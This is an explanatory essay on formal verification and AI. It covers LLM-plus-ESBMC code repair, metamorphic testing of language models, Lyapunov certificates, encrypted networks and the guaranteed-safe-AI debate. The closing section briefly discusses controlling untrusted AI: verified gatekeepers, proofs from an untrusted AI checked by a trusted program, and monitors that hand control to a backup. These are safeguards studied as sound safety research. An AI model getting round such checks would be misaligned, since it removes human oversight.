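*Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro, 2024) tests whether a language model can correct the faults that a verifier can only find. It examines memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array or failing to release memory, rather than the network's output.

They first needed many faulty programs. They took 505 network programs from NeuroCodeBench, removed the original safety properties, and used a tool called Mull to make small changes to the code. This produced 81,129 programs, possibly with some duplicates. A typical change replaces `<` with `<=`:

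```c
for (int i = 0; i <= 64; i++)   // should be i < 64
    sum += w[i] * x[i];         // w[64] and x[64] do not exist
```

The arrays have 64 entries, numbered 0 to 63, so the last pass through the loop reads past the end of them. ESBMC then had up to 300 seconds to classify each program as safe or unsafe. The study reports results for 25,952 of them. Although many runs timed out, ESBMC handled memory errors much better than properties of a network's output.

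In the repair loop, ESBMC finds an error, the language model receives the code and usually ESBMC's report and proposes a fix, and ESBMC checks the result. The team used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could accept at most about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), often too few for a whole program. The prompts therefore contained either a window of code around the fault or only the faulty line. The team tested each of 144 combinations of prompt, role and feedback on 100 programs.

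The model repaired more programs when it was shown less code. With the larger window, it often left out parts of the program, and no group of prompts averaged more than about 2% successful repairs. With a single line, the group averages ranged from zero to 10.5%. The best individual prompt repaired about 18%. It told the model to act as an "automated code repair tool", but the role mattered little, since telling it to act as a dog worked equally well with the larger window. The 18% figure may be partly luck, because it is the best of 144 results on only 100 programs each.

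The study's tables show that feedback from ESBMC had a mixed effect, although the study concludes that it made the model perform worse. With single lines, feedback reduced the share of patches that compiled from 55% to about 41%, but the share that removed the error rose from 5.3% to 7.1% when the feedback came after the code and to 9.6% when it came before.

Letting the model try again raised the best repair rate to about 25%. Retrying worked best when the team gave the model its earlier attempts in chronological order and turned off the randomness in its answers. Few repairs succeeded after the third attempt.

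Nobody has to trust the model in this arrangement, because ESBMC rejects a bad fix and only time is lost. The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it is only as good as the verifier and the property it checks. A passed memory check does not show that the network still computes the right function. In the example above, changing the condition to `i < 1` removes the memory error, but the program then ignores 63 of its 64 inputs. The repair study had removed the properties that might have caught such a change. Restoring them would give ESBMC the kind of problem on which it usually runs out of time.

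### Language models and verifiers in 2026

The repair rates from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but the division of labour between model and verifier remains more relevant. Models in 2026 can process much longer files, and programming agents can compile and test their own changes, so many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's failures no longer show what language models can do.

Cordeiro's group began developing ESBMC-AI, the repair tool used in the 2024 experiments, in 2023 without Manino. Dantas and colleagues describe it as an open-source framework that can use different models, including GPT-4, Claude and models with public weights. They cite success rates of up to 80% for buffer overflows and pointer errors, but that figure comes from the original work on other C programs and isn't directly comparable with the 25% on neural network code. The original ESBMC-AI prompt did badly in the 2024 study.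 With a single line in the prompt, 63% of the patches compiled but none removed the error.

Language models can also help with the proof itself. k-induction often fails to prove a true property because it needs an invariant, an additional fact about the loop that holds on every pass. In work from 2024, also without Manino, a language model generates invariants and ESBMC checks each one before using it. In a system called Lemur, a language model generates intermediate steps for a verifier to check. Dantas and colleagues report that Lemur solved 25 of 47 hard SV-COMP tasks, while ESBMC alone solved one.

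The check is weaker when the language model writes the property. *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell, Cordeiro and Zhao, 2025) presents SpecVerify, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements into formal properties for ESBMC to check. It was 46.5% accurate on nine control systems, similar to NASA's tool CoCoSim. Language models sometimes misread the requirements, and ESBMC can't detect this because it has no independent record of what the engineer meant. It may then correctly prove the wrong property.

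By 2026, agents were doing more of the work. Dantas and colleagues describe systems in which agents write each function's preconditions and postconditions and interpret the counterexamples, while a bounded model checker makes every decision that soundness depends on. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026) describes using Claude Code to write programs, invariants and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A person still reviews the statement to be proved and guides the overall strategy.

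Manino has played a small part in this line of research. Of Manino's publications listed in the dblp bibliography up to January 2026, only the 2024 repair study uses a language model to help verify software. The other papers on language models are about how the models behave.

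## What can verification guarantee about the safety of an AI system?

A verifier proves only the property that someone gives it. In the 2023 talk *A Tale of Two Oracles*, Manino asks where such properties can come from. Testers normally compare a system's output with the right answer, so to test every possible input they would need an oracle that supplies the right answer each time. But anyone who had such an oracle could use it in place of the system.

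Machine learning has its own version of this problem, which Manino calls the requirements paradox. Engineers train a network when they have examples of a task but no rules for it. Training minimises the average error on N examples,

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ and L measures how far the network's output is from it. This makes the network imitate the examples and sets no condition on inputs unlike them. With a full set of requirements, Manino argues, nobody would need machine learning at all. The properties that people do verify, such as robustness, fairness or the absence of backdoors, therefore only tell a system what not to do.

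The paradox doesn't hold for every task, because an answer can be easy to check against requirements but hard to find. For example, a program can quickly check that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same track at the same time, but finding a good timetable may take very long, and a neural network could help by proposing candidates. The paradox does hold for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where nobody has a complete check.

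### Testing language models without the right answers

Metamorphic testing needs no oracle because it compares a system's outputs with one another. Robustness testing is one example. Manino and co-authors reviewed earlier metamorphic tests for language models and concluded that all of them change a single input and compare the outputs before and after the change. In a 2022 paper, they proposed relations between several inputs.

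One relation concerns sentiment. Let s(x) be the score a model gives text x for being positive, and let T put the words "Thank you." in front of a text. For any two texts, the order of the scores should survive the change:

s(x₁) > s(x₂) ⇔ s(T(x₁)) > s(T(x₂)).

Nobody has to decide which text in a pair is really more positive. Every pair yields a test, so about 11,000 unlabelled texts gave more than 112 million tests. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, failed 5% to 10% of them, depending on the transformation.

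Another relation is transitivity. If a model classifies a and b as synonyms, and b and c as synonyms, it should also classify a and c as synonyms. The researchers applied the same rule to pairs in which one word is a broader term for the other, such as "plant" and "tree". RoBERTa broke these rules in 60% to 80% of the sampled cases, depending on the language.

Some of these violations may not be mistakes. The sentiment test counts every change of order as a violation, even when two texts have almost equal scores. Synonymy also isn't strictly transitive. "Solid" can mean "hard" and "hard" can mean "difficult", but "solid" doesn't mean "difficult". The rule for broader terms is more reliable. The percentages also come from small 2022 models trained for single tasks, so they are weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

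A further experiment gives better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. A classifier trained to recognise pairs of words in which neither is a type of the other, such as "animal" and "shoe", got every training example right. But in a sample of one million random pairs, only 86.7% of the relations between its outputs stayed the same when the researchers reworded the sentence around the words.

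### Writing the property down

Even when people agree on a property, they may be unable to express it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe several weaknesses of VNN-LIB, the usual language for such properties. A VNN-LIB file can refer to only one network, so it can't express the property CEG4N checks, that a compressed network agrees with the original. The formula for robustness fits on one line, but writing it in VNN-LIB takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The language also has no formally defined meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool interprets a file correctly. Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, fix much of this. Manino's slides from May 2026 list a version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, so some of these criticisms may be out of date.

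Even with a better language, we would still have to decide which inputs the property should cover. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and a network that reads road signs will never receive them, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them. But nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs the network will receive, so the property usually covers a small region around each training example instead. A photograph of a sign in fog may lie outside all of these regions, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it.

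Cordeiro and colleagues call a further problem the embedding gap. A program needs one function, e, to turn things in the world into numbers for the network and another, u, to turn the network's output back into something meaningful. A proof about the whole program takes three steps:

1. The network f has some property.
2. Any network with that property does its task correctly when it sits between e and u.
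3. Any component that does the task correctly makes the whole program safe.

Neural network verifiers carry out only step 1. Suppose a tool proves that a car's network always brakes when its distance input is below 0.2, and e divides the distance in metres by 100. The proof is meant to guarantee braking within 20 metres. If the sensor reports feet, the proof about the network is still correct, but it guarantees braking only within 20 feet, or about 6 metres.

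The gap also makes verification harder. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the verifier can treat the two values as separate cases, but 20 such inputs already allow more than a million combinations. Users therefore usually let each input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range covers both real answers, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither answer, and fail to verify a network that is safe on every real input. Of the languages that Cordeiro and colleagues survey, only Vehicle lets users describe e and u as part of the specification.

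In the abstract of *AI Security*, a 2025 seminar at the University of Manchester, Manino calls formal methods the key to several open problems in AI safety and security, "as long as we can settle on an unambiguous specification".

### From a network to a controller

A property of a network alone covers one decision. When a network steers a vehicle, each decision changes the next input, so safety depends on the whole sequence of decisions. Manino devoted part of the May 2026 talk to closed-loop specifications, which describe the whole sequence. For example, they may require a system never to leave a safe region, or to reach a target without passing through a dangerous region.

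Let x be the system's deviation from its target and u the controller's command. The physics determines how fast x changes, ẋ = F(x, u). A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that behaves like energy. In a region around the target it satisfies

V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x, u) < 0.

V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Because V keeps falling and is lowest at the target, a system that starts close enough must approach the target. The certificate thus proves how the system behaves over unlimited time, using a condition that a tool can check point by point. V can itself be a neural network.

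Quantization can break the last condition. In a simplified balancing task with ẋ = x + u, any deviation grows if the controller does nothing. The command u = −2x gives ẋ = −x. With V = x², V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so x approaches zero.

Now suppose the sensor rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.1. When x lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the sensor reads 0 and the controller does nothing, so the deviation grows again and V̇ = 2x² is positive. Once x passes 0.05, the reading jumps to 0.1 and the command becomes −0.2, which pushes x back. The system stays near the edge of this "dead zone", as Manino calls it, and never settles at zero.

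The certificate can be repaired by excluding a small region around the target from its conditions. In the example, V still falls everywhere outside the dead zone, so the weaker certificate proves that x ends up within 0.05 of the target. Real controllers also read their sensors only at intervals. If this one holds each command for a second, a deviation of 0.06 swings to −0.18 before the next reading, so the excluded region has to be larger.

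Manino studies these effects with Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham in "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", a project funded by Britain's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists it among 15 "opportunity seeds", which have budgets of up to £500,000 each. The University of Manchester's *Research Associate in AI Verification* (2025), an advert for an 18-month post starting that September, describes the project's subject as the gap between verified models and networks running on hardware. Manino's 2026 slides list fixing existing Lyapunov theory for controllers that use integers or floating-point numbers among the project's aims. They include no experimental results.

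Giacobbe brings experience of both halves of the problem. The homepage *Mirco Giacobbe* lists 2020 papers on Lyapunov neural networks and on quantized networks.

Giacobbe also heads Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham. Its proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, lists Manino as one of nine team members without describing their roles. Zeroth wants to develop proof certificates, and software to find and check them, for systems that involve chance and interact with the physical world. It reports £1,168,007 in funding from ARIA. Zeroth promises safety assurance "with mathematical certainty" in the proposal, but Manino does not promise this in his own talks.

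### Designing a guarantee into an encrypted network

Verification can also guide the design of a system. Manino has worked on networks that process encrypted data, so that a company can run a model on a customer's data without seeing it. The customer encrypts the input, the company's server computes on the encrypted input, and only the customer can decrypt the result.

In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) study CKKS, the standard encryption scheme for running neural networks on encrypted data. CKKS allows only additions, multiplications and shifts of position within a list, so it can't compute the ReLU function, max(0, z). Designers therefore replace ReLU and other activation functions with polynomials, which are accurate only within a chosen range.

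The polynomial p(z) = z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of ReLU between −1 and 1, but at z = 10 it gives about 55, while ReLU gives 10. If the next two layers apply p again, the value grows to about 1,544 and then to 1.2 million. Kern and colleagues use polynomials of degree up to 247, which can grow far faster. A number too large for the encryption to represent wraps around and corrupts the result. The server can't detect this because it handles only encrypted numbers.

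Designers usually choose the ranges by running sample data and recording the smallest and largest values. To test this practice, Kern and colleagues fed networks data from outside the sample and searched for small rotations, shifts and noise that would push an activation out of its range. For the tabular credit data, they searched for small changes to the values instead. The table shows how many inputs produced an out-of-range activation.

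| Network | New data | Unaltered | After the search | Certified design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data | other half of the dataset | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | digits from another collection | 5.18% | 12.30% | 0% |
| Small photo classifier | new photos of the same kinds | 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Larger photo classifier | new photos of the same kinds | 0% | 46.70% | 0% |

The result for unaltered digits matters most in practice, because ordinary handwriting from a different source caused the failures without any attacker. Leaving a chosen range doesn't always corrupt the output, but when the researchers ran some of the digit cases under real encryption, every one produced an error.

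Kern and colleagues' certified design works through the network layer by layer. First, α-CROWN computes the lowest and highest values that can reach each activation for any allowed input. The method then fits a polynomial to the activation over that range and calculates the polynomial's largest error, ε. It adds an unknown error between −ε and ε to the activation's output, so the bounds for later layers include the effect of the approximation. Kern and colleagues prove that, in the finished network, no allowed input can push the value reaching an activation outside its computed range.

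The same method bounds how much the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's. For one digit classifier, whose outputs ranged from about −19 to 25, the bound was 0.0003 and accuracy did not change. For the larger photo classifier, whose outputs ranged from about −15 to 20, the bound was 18.64. The proof still rules out overflows but guarantees almost nothing about the classifier's answer. Its accuracy fell from 77.28% to 75.13% with polynomials of degree 247, and to 65.20% with degree 119.

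The proof also leaves out the small random errors that encryption adds. Kern and colleagues measured these on samples and left proving anything about them to future work. Their largest networks had about 10,300 neurons, and they expect looser bounds on deeper ones. Manino's slides mention encrypted inference for language models with eight billion parameters, which are far too large for this method. The example does meet Manino's condition of an unambiguous specification, because "every value stays in its range" doesn't depend on what people would consider harmful.

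### The debate on provable AI safety

Some researchers want much broader guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier. The verifier checks an AI system's outputs against the specification, using the world model to predict their consequences.

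ARIA makes a similar case for proof. It expects future AI systems to be powerful enough to improve or threaten civilisation on a global scale. Such systems might exploit situations that no person has experienced or understood, so ARIA considers testing too unreliable to certify them. It also believes people will eventually be able to model the physical and social conditions on which human wellbeing depends.

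These are ARIA's beliefs, and its funding of Manino's project is no evidence that Manino shares them. Manino appears to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, how governments should regulate AI, or the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Manino's talks and papers deal with narrower failures, such as a wrong classification, an unstable controller or a corrupted output.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, collected and answered the main objections to guaranteed safe AI in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Many came from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He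 concludes that a proof would apply only to a simplified model of the world. Ammann quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that some proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

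Harm may be even harder to formalise than physics. In the online discussion of Dickson's article, one commenter accepts that a programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The programmer couldn't prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect. Robin Young argues more generally, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete, using information theory. Young also reports that simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That result is less damaging, because neural network verification is also NP-complete and tools still solve thousands of instances.

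Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. When a commenter asked whether this meant proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of building software, cryptography and hardware that provably withstand attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could also supply a design with a proof, which a simple trusted program would check before anyone used the design. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since passed that level, so the labour of finding proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2024, but choosing what to prove is still difficult.

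In reply, Ammann concedes that guarantees concern a model but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that could really happen, even if it also allows things that couldn't. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, can be true without predicting the exact temperature. A guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. If measurements begin to contradict the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system.

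This is a good answer for a machine when engineers understand its physics and can measure it. But no proof can establish that a world model includes everything important, and a monitor helps only if it detects the deviation in time. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it, and bounds on temperature offer little guidance on either problem.

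ARIA has since narrowed its programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now funding eight projects, with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Ammann doesn't present the change as a concession to the critics, but it favours systems whose behaviour engineers can specify more precisely than they can specify harm to people. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications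 and assumptions, which people still have to check.
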